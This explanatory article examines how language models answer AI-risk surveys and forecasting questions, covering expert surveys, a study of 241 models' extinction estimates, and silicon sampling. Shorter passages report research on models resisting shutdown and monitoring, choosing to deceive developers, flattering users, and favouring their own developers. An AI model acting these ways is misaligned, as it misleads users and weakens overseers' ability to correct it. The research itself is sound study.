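# Language models answering expert surveys and forecasting platforms about AI risk

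## How estimates of AI risk are collected and how model answers get into them

Estimates of the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are usually probabilities, such as a 5% chance of human extinction. There are no past cases from which to calculate such a number, so researchers ask people for their judgment through surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms. They then combine the answers into a single figure, called an aggregate, which is most often the median (the middle answer when the answers are sorted) or the mean.

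Language models can now answer the same questions. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A model answer is a language model's answer to a survey or forecasting question. It can reach the public labeled as a model's work or under a person's name. How much that matters depends on where the estimate comes from and what it measures.

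### Surveys of AI researchers

The 5% figure comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran over three weeks that October. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The team invited around 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. Both measures were meant to keep people with strong views about extinction from being overrepresented in the sample.

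Most respondents saw only some of the questions. The question about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" had three versions: a general one, one about human inability to control AI systems, and one limited to the next hundred years. Each respondent got one version at random. The general version had 1,321 answers with a median of 5%, and the other two had medians of 5% or 10%, though individual researchers differed widely.

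Wording mattered far more elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The aggregate forecast put a 50% chance at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence that even the aggregates are not an accurate guide to the future.

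*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is a later and larger survey, based on 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024 from researchers who had recently published AI papers. It asked about attitudes and deliberately left out probabilities, because the paper argues that asking for forecasts treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how unsure and divided they are. When asked an open question about what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% of researchers gave an answer about existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each drew about three times as many answers.

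The 3% and the 5% are compatible, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The two teams do disagree about method. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which fits the number of responses in the final dataset. AI Impacts also ran another round of its own survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

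### Panels, platforms and markets

Other projects recruit fewer people and ask more of them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Williams reports, in a post written with the institute, that the 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had scored near the top in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants forecast on 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. Grace and colleagues cite median forecasts of 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts for extinction caused by AI before 2100.

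The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers of the kind that governments consult. About once a month they answer five or six questions with a probability or a range for some quantity, and write out their reasons. They earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy and for the best rationales. Most questions are about things like investment, electricity use or scores on AI tests. A question in the ninth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, came closer to the subject of extinction. It was about the chance of a catastrophe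 that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and from AI directly.

Metaculus is a website, open to the public, where thousands of people forecast on questions written by users and staff. Each question has rules, set in advance, for deciding its answer. Once the question is resolved, meaning its answer has been decided, each forecaster receives a score. The published aggregate, called the community prediction, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus distinguishes itself from opinion polls, which ask what people feel or prefer and often have no right answer.

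On a prediction market, unlike on Metaculus, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. A market on human extinction works badly because nobody would be around to collect the winnings. Traders can still bet on what experts will say about the risk. Manifold, a site that uses play money, has a market called *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, which pays out according to whether the median answer in the next AI Impacts survey exceeds 5%. The price at one point stood at 64%. This was the traders' estimate of the chance that the median would exceed 5%, not of the chance of a catastrophe.

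### Beliefs and events

A median of 5% can be a measurement of what AI researchers believe or a forecast of what will happen, and the two are easy to confuse. The measurement is correct if it matches what the median would have been had every researcher replied, even if researchers predict poorly. A forecast is judged against what happens, regardless of who made it.

A model answer can therefore be useful for one purpose and useless for the other. Suppose that researchers as a group are much too optimistic about AI risk. If a model accurately reproduces their median estimate, a pollster can use it to learn what researchers believe, but a planner who relies on it will underestimate the risk. A model with better judgment than the researchers would be valuable to the planner, but if someone secretly added its more accurate answers to the survey, they would distort the survey's measure of what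 researchers believe.

AI Impacts gives two reasons for collecting researchers' guesses even when those guesses are probably unreliable. First, policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, so they may as well be informed. A good enough model could help inform them. Second, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey showed otherwise. Evidence against that claim has to come from researchers' own answers.

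Estimates of AI risk also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. The audience had chosen to attend, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so the gap is weak evidence of who was right. But it does show that such an estimate reflects the population surveyed, and a language model belongs to no such population, whatever role a prompt assigns it.

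Even specialists can confuse a forecast of what people will believe with a forecast of what will happen. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. A reader objected that this probably misreported the result. The question had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the world. The 23% is a forecast of panelists' opinions, which may or may not match the actual progress.

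### Questions that resolve and questions that cannot

Unlike opinions, forecasts of events can eventually be checked. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. In July 2025, for instance, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%.

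Forecasts of extinction are harder to score. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. If people are still here in 2100, that outcome is only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% as under the AI experts' 3%, so it barely favours either group. The general question in the researcher survey is harder still to score, because it has no end date and so can never resolve as "no".

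The tournament's organisers wanted to test whether the people who do best on questions that resolve should also be trusted on extinction. So far the results don't support this, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero. More questions resolve in 2030, which may change the picture. For now, a good score on near-term questions, whether from a person or a model, is weak evidence about whose extinction estimate to believe.

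LEAP asks about both near-term and distant outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026 in which panelists forecast the length of software task that AI would complete reliably by the end of the year. That question resolves within months against a published benchmark. Panelists also forecast whether, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, a question that may take decades to resolve and will be decided by a vote.

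### How model answers enter

The most transparent route is to ask a model openly and publish the reply as the model's own. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the researcher survey, word for word. Nobody could mistake the results for a poll of people, although readers might compare the two if a headline sets them side by side.

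A researcher can also tell the model to answer as somebody else. A simulated respondent is a model instructed to answer as a person of a given description, and a simulated expert is one instructed to answer as a specialist. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) applies a related idea to the future of AI. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts make estimates, see or discuss one another's reasons, and estimate again. This study replaced the experts' commentary with text from language models. The paper discloses this, but the output has the form of expert opinion, and a later reader who sees only the final figure could mistake it for expert opinion.

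Language models take part in forecasting platforms as bots, which are programs that submit forecasts without a person deciding each one. Organisers often register the bots and compare them with people. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists quarterly contests in which Metaculus set bots against professional forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, where top humans and AI systems face the same fifty or so questions each season. The platform's rules determine whether a bot's forecast also counts towards the public aggregate. In a market, a bot's trades move the price directly. An account with a robot symbol beside its name commented on the Manifold (2024) question about the researcher survey, asking the question's creator how it would resolve, and placed an order on "no".

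The remaining routes are harder to see. An AI-assisted respondent is a person who consults a language model and then submits an answer as their own. Experts answering LEAP's surveys may be tempted to do this. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, every forecast needs a written rationale, and good rationales can win prizes. Consulting a chatbot may also improve the forecast, and accurate forecasts can win prizes too. The survey timer stops when a respondent leaves the page, so it does not record time spent with a chatbot in another window. Aggregate forecasts are at risk if many respondents consult the same few models because, as Metaculus notes, individual biases balance out only if the whole group is not biased in the same way.

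Finally, a respondent can have a model fill in the whole questionnaire without disclosing it, either for the payment or to be rid of the task. A source's exposure to this depends on how it recruits, whether it pays and when it ran. AI Impacts writes to named authors, which keeps strangers out but doesn't show who wrote the reply. LEAP draws its public sample from an online panel and pays $8 a survey. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, which removes one motive. The XPT closed a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its forecasts are about as free of chatbot text as any in this field can be. LEAP has run entirely since that release.

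### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The probabilities come first from the training text. Developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of writing. As Kauk points out, that collection may include the researcher survey and its published results, in which case a model's answer of 5% or 10% could partly reflect those results. Developers then shift the probabilities again through alignment training, in which they show the model examples of the behaviour they want or reward it for such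 behaviour. This training can affect whether the model gives a number at all on a contested question, and how cautious that number is.

The prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, also influences the estimate. Kauk's prompt contained the survey question, followed by requests for a probability between 0 and 1, a 90% interval around it, a most likely cause and a short explanation. A prompt that began by describing a worried safety researcher, or by listing the odds of other rare events, could lead the model to a different estimate. Wording affects people's answers too. Grace and colleagues cite a finding that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was phrased.

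Even with the same model and prompt, answers can vary because each token is drawn at random. If a model gives the digit 1 a probability of 60% after "0." and the digit 0 a probability of 35%, most runs will report something like 0.1, and about a third will report something like 0.05 or 0.02. When a model writes out its reasoning first, two runs can diverge at many more points. Users can often reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Kauk kept each provider's default, as most people do.

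He ran every query five times to measure how much the answers varied between runs. Differences between models and their reasoning settings accounted for 54% of the variation among single answers, and differences between runs of the same model at the same setting accounted for the other 46%. Averaging five runs raised the share from models and settings to 85%. The named cause of catastrophe varied less between runs than the numerical estimate did, but all five runs agreed on the cause in only 72% of cases.

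## What language models say when asked the AI risk question directly

In November 2026, the 241 language models in Kauk's study gave a median answer of 10% to the general extinction question, twice the researchers' median of 5%.

Kauk found the models on OpenRouter, a commercial service that offers many developers' models through one interface. Its catalogue held 452 entries. He removed duplicates and models with a narrower purpose, such as coding, role-play or translation, and queried the rest at every reasoning setting they offered. The reasoning setting controls how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. None of the models could search the web. The 3,330 queries cost about $35, and 96.7% produced a usable answer. Of the 110 failures, 70 were technical, so at most 40, or about 1.2% of all queries, were refusals to give a number.

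### Model answers beside researchers' answers

For this comparison, Kauk used the mean of each model's five answers at its default setting. The table shows these means next to the answers Grace and colleagues collected in October 2023 to the three versions of the question. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their mean.

| Who answered | Version of the question | Number | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
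|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | General | 241 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 4.6 points |
| AI researchers | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points |
| AI researchers | Through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 points |
| AI researchers | Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The models differed most from the researchers in the spread of their answers. The middle 90% of model answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers who answered the same version of the question. Surveys on other subjects show a similar pattern, called variance collapse, in which models' answers vary much less than those of the people they are meant to imitate. Kauk did not ask his models to imitate anyone, but a reader who saw only their answers would think the question far more settled than it is.

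Whether the models' answers are higher than the researchers' depends on which average is used. The models' median is twice the researchers', but their mean is more than a third lower. A minority of researchers gave very high probabilities, which raise the researchers' mean to 16.2% without affecting their median. The models have no such minority, so their mean and median are nearly the same. An answer of 10% is not unusual for a researcher, since between 41% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the version of the question.

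Part of the gap in spread arises because each researcher answered once, whereas Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some of the variation. By Kauk's figures, chance differences between runs account for 46% of the variation among single answers and 15% after averaging five. A rough correction based on these figures gives single answers a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, a quarter of the researchers' 23. A single answer would typically differ from the model's average by about 4 points. One answer of 7% from a chatbot is therefore little guide to how that model compares with others, though the average of five runs separates the models fairly well.

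The two sets of answers are also three years apart, and researchers might answer differently now, though the survey's past results suggest that the figures change slowly. In 2022, 149 researchers answered the general version with a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%, and the results barely changed over the following year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Price, age, origin and reasoning

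Price was the clearest predictor of a model's estimate. After adjusting for release date, the developer's region, reasoning level and other characteristics, Kauk found that the estimate from an otherwise typical model rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Kauk treats price as a rough stand-in for capability because developers tend to charge more for more capable models.

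This association has at least two plausible explanations, which cannot be distinguished using the data. More capable models may reason better about the risk. They may also have retained more of what people have published about it, including estimates well above the survey's median.

Release date had no detectable effect on the estimates, but newer models' estimates varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released on or after that date. Kauk suggests that newer models may share more training data, including published estimates, or that their developers may use similar alignment methods.

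An older study found much wider disagreement, though on another question. In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked the top 16 models in a public ranking based on users' votes how likely it was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive by late 2030. The answers ranged from 3% (Reka-Core) to 47.6% (OpenAI's GPT-4o), with a median of 12.5%. The two studies are weak evidence that models have converged since then, because one was about when AGI will arrive and the other about extinction risk, and their prompts had little in common. Kauk's comparison of older and newer models on one prompt is better evidence.

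Davide and colleagues also compared their median with the researcher survey and reported close agreement, because the survey's aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027. But their median was for the end of 2030, and a forecast that reaches 10% in 2027 and keeps rising must be higher by then. They then had the models grade one another's forecasts, and the grades were consistent. This consistency shows agreement among the models but doesn't establish whether any of the forecasts was good.

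In Kauk's data, models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than models from American developers, by about the difference between 12% and 10%. This result is fragile, because a joint test of the three regions (the United States, China and everywhere else) fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Whether a developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that define it) made no detectable difference.

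Reasoning effort hardly changed the estimate either, but it did change the 90% interval that Kauk requested around each estimate. Compared with medium effort, the upper end of the interval was 1.5 points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at maximum effort. The lower end moved much less, so more reasoning mostly widened the interval upward. The interval is best read as a loose expression of doubt, because it is not obvious what it means for the probability of a one-off event to lie within a range. The stable average estimate is more informative. If models worked out their estimates from arguments about AI, longer reasoning would probably move some of them up or down. A stable average fits better with a number that is set before the reasoning starts, although upward and downward moves could also cancel out.

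### Loss of control as the named cause

Models chose the most likely cause of the catastrophe from four options. At default settings, they chose loss of control over AI, which the prompt labelled "rogue AI", in 88% of answers. They chose competitive pressure between companies or countries in 10%, accidents within organisations in 1%, and malicious use in almost none. Of the 241 models, 221 chose loss of control in most runs.

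So the models' answers agreed on the cause even more than on the number, though the format exaggerates the agreement. A model that rated loss of control slightly more likely than an AI race would choose it every time, and so would a model that treated it as the only real danger. The 88% is therefore not the share of the risk that models attribute to loss of control. The options also overlap. Kauk's description of an AI race includes companies and armies that "cede control to AIs", so a model that predicted competition would end in a loss of control could reasonably have chosen either.

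### The sample, the prompt and the published polls

OpenRouter's catalogue lists models for sale, and Kauk counted each model once. A developer with twenty models therefore has twenty times as much influence on the median as a developer with one, and an obscure model counts as much as one that millions of people use. There were about seven models per developer, and models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so the 241 models' answers carry much less independent information than answers from 241 people. The median describes this catalogue in one week of November 2026. Weighting the models by how many people use them could give a different median.

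All the answers also come from a single English prompt, which described the four causes after asking the question. Every model therefore processed text about bioterrorism, autonomous weapons and power-seeking AI before it produced a probability. Kauk shuffled the order of the causes, which prevents a preference for whichever came first from distorting the totals but cannot show what the models would have answered without the list.

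The researcher survey gives some reason to think the list matters. Human inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet researchers asked about that route gave a median of 10%, while those asked the general question gave 5%, and the same gap appeared in 2022. Mentioning a specific route to disaster seems to raise people's estimates. If models react the same way, Kauk's prompt raised their answers, possibly by enough to explain the whole difference between the two medians. He ran a pilot with an earlier prompt but did not analyse it. For a few dollars, sending the bare question to the same 241 models would show whether the list raised their answers.

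A harder problem is that the question and its results have been public since early 2024. Kauk searched the models' explanations for words such as "survey", "experts" and "forecasters", and 18% contained at least one. This is a crude measure of how much the models rely on published estimates, because it counts explanations that only mention that experts disagree and misses models that repeat a published figure without naming the source. The prompt also required the explanation to come after the number, so if a model did no reasoning beforehand, its explanation is weak evidence of how it produced the number.

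In some cases the borrowing is explicit. Opper, a software vendor that publishes polls of language models, asked several of them about the claim that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, rejected the claim and cited the 2023 AI Impacts survey, with a median of "~5-10%". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates by well-known people, including 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and around 20% from Musk. A model that reproduced a rough average of the survey results and these figures would answer close to 10% without any analysis of its own. Kauk thinks something like this is the most likely explanation, and that alignment training also shapes the result. This would not settle whether the figure could still be evidence about the risk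 itself.

In another of Opper's polls, the prompt told 49 models to build a mathematical model of the risk using only their own inputs and to ignore anyone else's estimate. The median answer was 21%. The result might mean that published polls hold the usual answer down, but this question covered catastrophic as well as existential risk, and a broader outcome should get a higher probability. Telling a model to ignore the polls also doesn't remove them from its parameters. A proper test would require models whose training data never included the estimates, as Kauk suggests.

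### The form of the question and the opinions of the person asking

Asking models to choose a range instead of giving a number may change their answers considerably. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 all chose the range from 26% to 50% for the risk of catastrophe, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast chose lower ranges. Almost every model in Kauk's study averaged below 16%. Opper polled only five models and worded the question differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of ranges. It does show how easily someone could publish a much higher figure than Kauk's and truthfully attribute it to leading models.

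Models also tend to agree with the person asking, which is called sycophancy. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured it in 18 models on 349 claims from seven subject areas. For each claim they generated 32 prompts, some written as if by a believer and some as if by a sceptic, and screened out prompts that offered new evidence. Other language models then judged how probable the claim seemed to the user and how probable the reply made it sound. The score measures how much the second probability changes when the first changes, with each probability p converted to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A score of 0 means the user's opinion has no effect, and 100 would mean the reply moves as far as the user does.

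In ordinary conversation, developers' current flagship models scored from 1, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 28, for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Every model scored higher when users assigned it a task instead of discussing the claim, with the flagships scoring between 17 and 70.

Suppose a model tells a user who sounds undecided that there is a 10% chance AI will cause extinction, and then answers a user who sounds 90% sure that it will. With a score of 1, the model would still give about 10%. It would give 17% with a score of 28, and 34% with a score of 70. The scores are averages over many subjects, so the effect for AI risk could be larger or smaller.

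This effect probably didn't influence Kauk's result, because his prompt was a plain question with no hint of what he thought. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no sycophancy in their answers to questions, but did find it in their responses to statements of opinion. The danger is greater for an AI-assisted respondent, who may already hold a view and may ask the model to write up the reasons for it. That request is a task, and even Claude Fable 5 had a score of 19 on tasks. The model's write-up could look like independent support for the opinion the person started with.

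### Language and assigned role

Kauk names language as something still to test, and research on related subjects suggests that it could matter. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated respondents with real people from Nanjing and Hong Kong on their willingness to take risks. Two OpenAI models came closer to the real answers when prompted in English than in Chinese, even though neither group of people had answered in English. If a model overstated or understated people's caution in English, it erred further in the same direction in Chinese. Because attitudes to risk differ from beliefs about how large a risk is, the study cannot be used to predict which way a Chinese version of the extinction question would move the answers.

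Assigning a model a role can reveal differences that a plain question does not. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers to questionnaires about morals and values with those of Chinese and American participants. On the moral questionnaire, models with no assigned role answered more like Americans, and Chinese-made models did so at least as much as others. When models were told to answer as a Chinese or an American person, the Chinese-made models leaned less towards the American answers. This is a reason for caution about the small regional difference in Kauk's results, since he assigned no role and the difference might grow, shrink or reverse if he did.

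Roles can also change what a model says about AI. *Consciousness Cluster* describes tests on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious. When the researchers instructed it to act as if it were conscious, it became much more negative about being shut down and about people monitoring its reasoning. A model in that role might also give a different estimate of the danger from AI, but the tests did not measure this.

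### What developers' training changes

The same researchers produced a weaker version of this effect without the role instruction, by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 600 examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings. None of the examples mentioned shutdown or monitoring, yet the model's opinions on both shifted in the same direction as under the role instruction. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 expressed similar opinions with no extra training. Developers routinely train models in how to talk about themselves, and this result suggests that such training can change opinions about AI that the developer did not intend to change.

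Text about AI in the original training data also affects how models answer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then described situations facing an AI and had the models choose between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered this rate to 31%. Adding invented documents about AIs, equal to about 1% of the text, lowered it to 9% when those AIs behaved well and raised it to 51% when they behaved badly.

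Much of the benefit of the good examples survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The harm from the bad examples did not, and the model trained on them ended up behaving somewhat better than the one trained on ordinary text. All these figures measure choices in imagined situations, and nobody asked the models for the probability of a catastrophe. Still, the choices amount to predictions of how an AI would act, and an estimate of the risk from rogue AI depends on the same prediction, so training text that changes the choices probably changes the estimate too.

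Models may also overrate AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, had models predict salaries from job descriptions. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by about 10%. Such a bias could raise risk estimates if a model overrates what AI can achieve, or lower them if it simply favours AI.

A more specific worry is that models may favor their own developers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the probability that the "AI bubble", the boom in AI investment, would burst within five years. Each question began with a remark that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was a different company. The differences for two other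 Claude models were 2.3 and 3.2 points. Two GPT models showed no consistent difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about one point higher when the user mentioned Google, its developer.

The company could be relevant there, because a model might take the question to be about that investment. A second test avoids this by naming a company that has no bearing on the answer. The user quoted a post that criticised language models and tagged one company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach AGI through language models by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3 points higher when the tag was Anthropic, and Gemini gave one about 4 points lower when the tag was Google. These biases depended on wording. Gemini's was nearly 10 points in a casually phrased version of the question and disappeared in a formal one. The models' reasoning seldom mentioned any conflict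 of interest in this test, so reading a model's explanation is a poor way to detect such a bias.

The GPT models' neutral result does not hold for every task. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek all discuss their own developer's controversies more favourably than other models do.

After training, developers can still influence answers through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat product places before the user's message. Betley and colleagues told the model that a charitable donation depended on whether its estimate of an odd quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, was above or below a threshold. Claude models often shifted their estimates to secure the donation. Adding the published system prompt of Anthropic's chat product cut this bias by more than half in Claude Opus 4.6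 and 4.7. Kauk used no system prompt, so people who ask the same models the extinction question in a chat product may get different numbers.

His question did not mention any company, so a model's bias toward its developer is unlikely to have affected the answer much. It is also unclear which answer would serve a developer best. A low number might reassure customers, but Anthropic's chief executive has publicly given an estimate of 10% to 25%. Such bias is more likely to distort forecasts about a named company, such as whether its next model will cause a serious accident.

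## How closely simulated respondents match the people they stand for

Kauk asked language models for their own estimates of the risk from AI. Someone who wants to know what people think can instead replace a whole survey sample with simulated respondents, a method called silicon sampling. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey companies such as Qualtrics have begun trials of simulated panels. Most tests of the method use questions about politics, morals, taste or the economy. They show what kinds of error to expect in a simulated survey about AI risk, but not how large the errors would be.

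### How a silicon sample is made

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used 2,012 people's answers to 27 questions from the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals. Eight questions were about the effects of immigration, and 19 were about whether acts such as divorce or theft can be justified. They wrote a short description of each person from 14 recorded details, including age, sex, education, job, religion and ethnicity.

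The team told GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, that the year was 2020 and that a researcher had come to ask for its views. They then gave it the description, in the form "You are a 45-year-old man", and told it to answer as that person. The survey questions followed with their numbered options, and the model returned a number for each question. The team repeated this 30 times for every person, which produced 60,360 sets of answers to compare with the real ones. It cost about $600 to send the questions in small batches and about $300 to send them all in one prompt, which was no less accurate overall.

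A silicon sample can match the real survey on one measure but not on others. Suppose a team simulated the AI Impacts survey of researchers and got the same median, 5%. The spread could still be wrong, with every simulated answer between 3% and 8% when most real answers ran from 0% to 70%. Simulated academics might give higher estimates than simulated industry staff when the real ones did not. The simulation could also get the relations between answers wrong, such as whether people who expect human-level AI soon also give a high probability of extinction. And the simulated version of a particular researcher might not give that researcher's answer. If every individual answer matched, all the other measures would match too.

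### The founding claim and the early objections

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-3 to simulate respondents to a long-running survey of American voters. Ma and colleagues report that the simulated respondents' average probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, compared with 0.404 for the real ones. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that this work compared groups and did not check whether the model had predicted each person correctly.

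In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions clustered around those of younger, liberal people in rich Western democracies. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues reported that simulated answers varied too little. They also found that analysts studying how opinions depend on age, sex or income would often reach different conclusions from simulated data than from real data.

Bisbee and colleagues found that every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, but this is a loose test. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, any simulated average from 0% to 100% would pass.

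### Averages

In Singapore, the simulated averages missed the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations per question. Lam and colleagues call this moderately faithful, but a random sample of four or five Singaporeans would typically miss by about as much. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) formalizes this kind of comparison. It selects a number of simulated answers that still gives a trustworthy margin of error, and treats that number as the size of the human sample the model can replace. The number is smaller when the model is further from the real population.

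Simulated averages were too high on some questions and too low on others, so shifting them all in the same direction would not correct the results. On a scale from 0 to 2, real respondents averaged 1.24 on whether immigrants fill important jobs, while simulated respondents averaged 2.00, the maximum. Simulated respondents were also more accepting of divorce and homosexuality, but less accepting of theft, bribery and cheating on benefits.

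Ma and colleagues found much larger errors when they simulated 9,249 Americans' answers about which of 17 music genres they liked. Real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, while simulated ones liked between 40% and 46%, depending on the model's developer. Among real respondents, 19% liked folk music, compared with 82% of those simulated with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Simulating people's forecasts is more relevant to AI risk surveys than simulating their tastes. *Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025) simulated 200 respondents to a monthly survey in which American households forecast inflation and house prices. The model, Llama 3 8B, received a description of each person and usually a local news article from that month. Over 13 months, the simulated average moved up and down with the real one fairly closely for inflation (a correlation of 0.76) and less closely for house prices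 (0.47).

A model asked to answer as of a past date may use information from after that date. Rillo told another model, Qwen3 8B, that it was June 2019 and asked about economic risks in the coming year. In 11.6% of its responses, the answer or the written reasoning contained "COVID-19" or "pandemic". When he set the date to June 2018, no response contained either term. Simulating AI researchers as of 2022 has the same problem, because the model's training data probably covers later developments in AI.

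### Spread

In Singapore, the simulated answers varied much less than the real ones. Their standard deviation averaged only 23% or 24% of the real one, depending on how the team sent the questions. On eight questions, including those about theft, bribery and terrorism, the simulated answers had no measurable spread. Answers about homosexuality were the main exception, with 66% to 70% of the real spread.

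Ordinary statistical models have the same problem, because people with the same description give different answers, and a best guess based on the description leaves those differences out. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this effect in 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. Background and personal values together predicted about 19% of the variance in people's answers. Even if a statistical model made the best possible use of these descriptions, giving each person the average answer for people like them, its answers would have only about 19% of the real variance, or 44% of the real standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

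Ku and colleagues had language models and standard statistical methods predict the answers to 14 questions from a 2024 election survey in Taiwan, and observed variance collapse in both kinds of model. One of the statistical methods was a random forest, which averages many decision trees fitted to real answers. The table compares their results with those from Singapore.

| Study | What produced the answers | Information about each person | Standard deviation, as a share of the real one |
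|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 14 personal details | 23–24% |
| Ku and colleagues | Logistic regression | 5 personal details | 38% |
| Ku and colleagues | Random forest | 5 personal details and 28 other answers | 72% |
| Ku and colleagues | Three language models | 5 personal details and 28 other answers | 67–85% |

The language models kept about as much of the spread as the random forest did. It helped that the prompt included the percentage of the population that gave each answer, which a researcher with a new question would not know. The amount of information about each person probably matters too, since answers to 28 other questions distinguish people much better than a few personal details do.

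Running a model many times restored little of the missing variation when Suchecki and Florès tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The variation between runs was 12% of the variation among real people that their descriptions could not predict.

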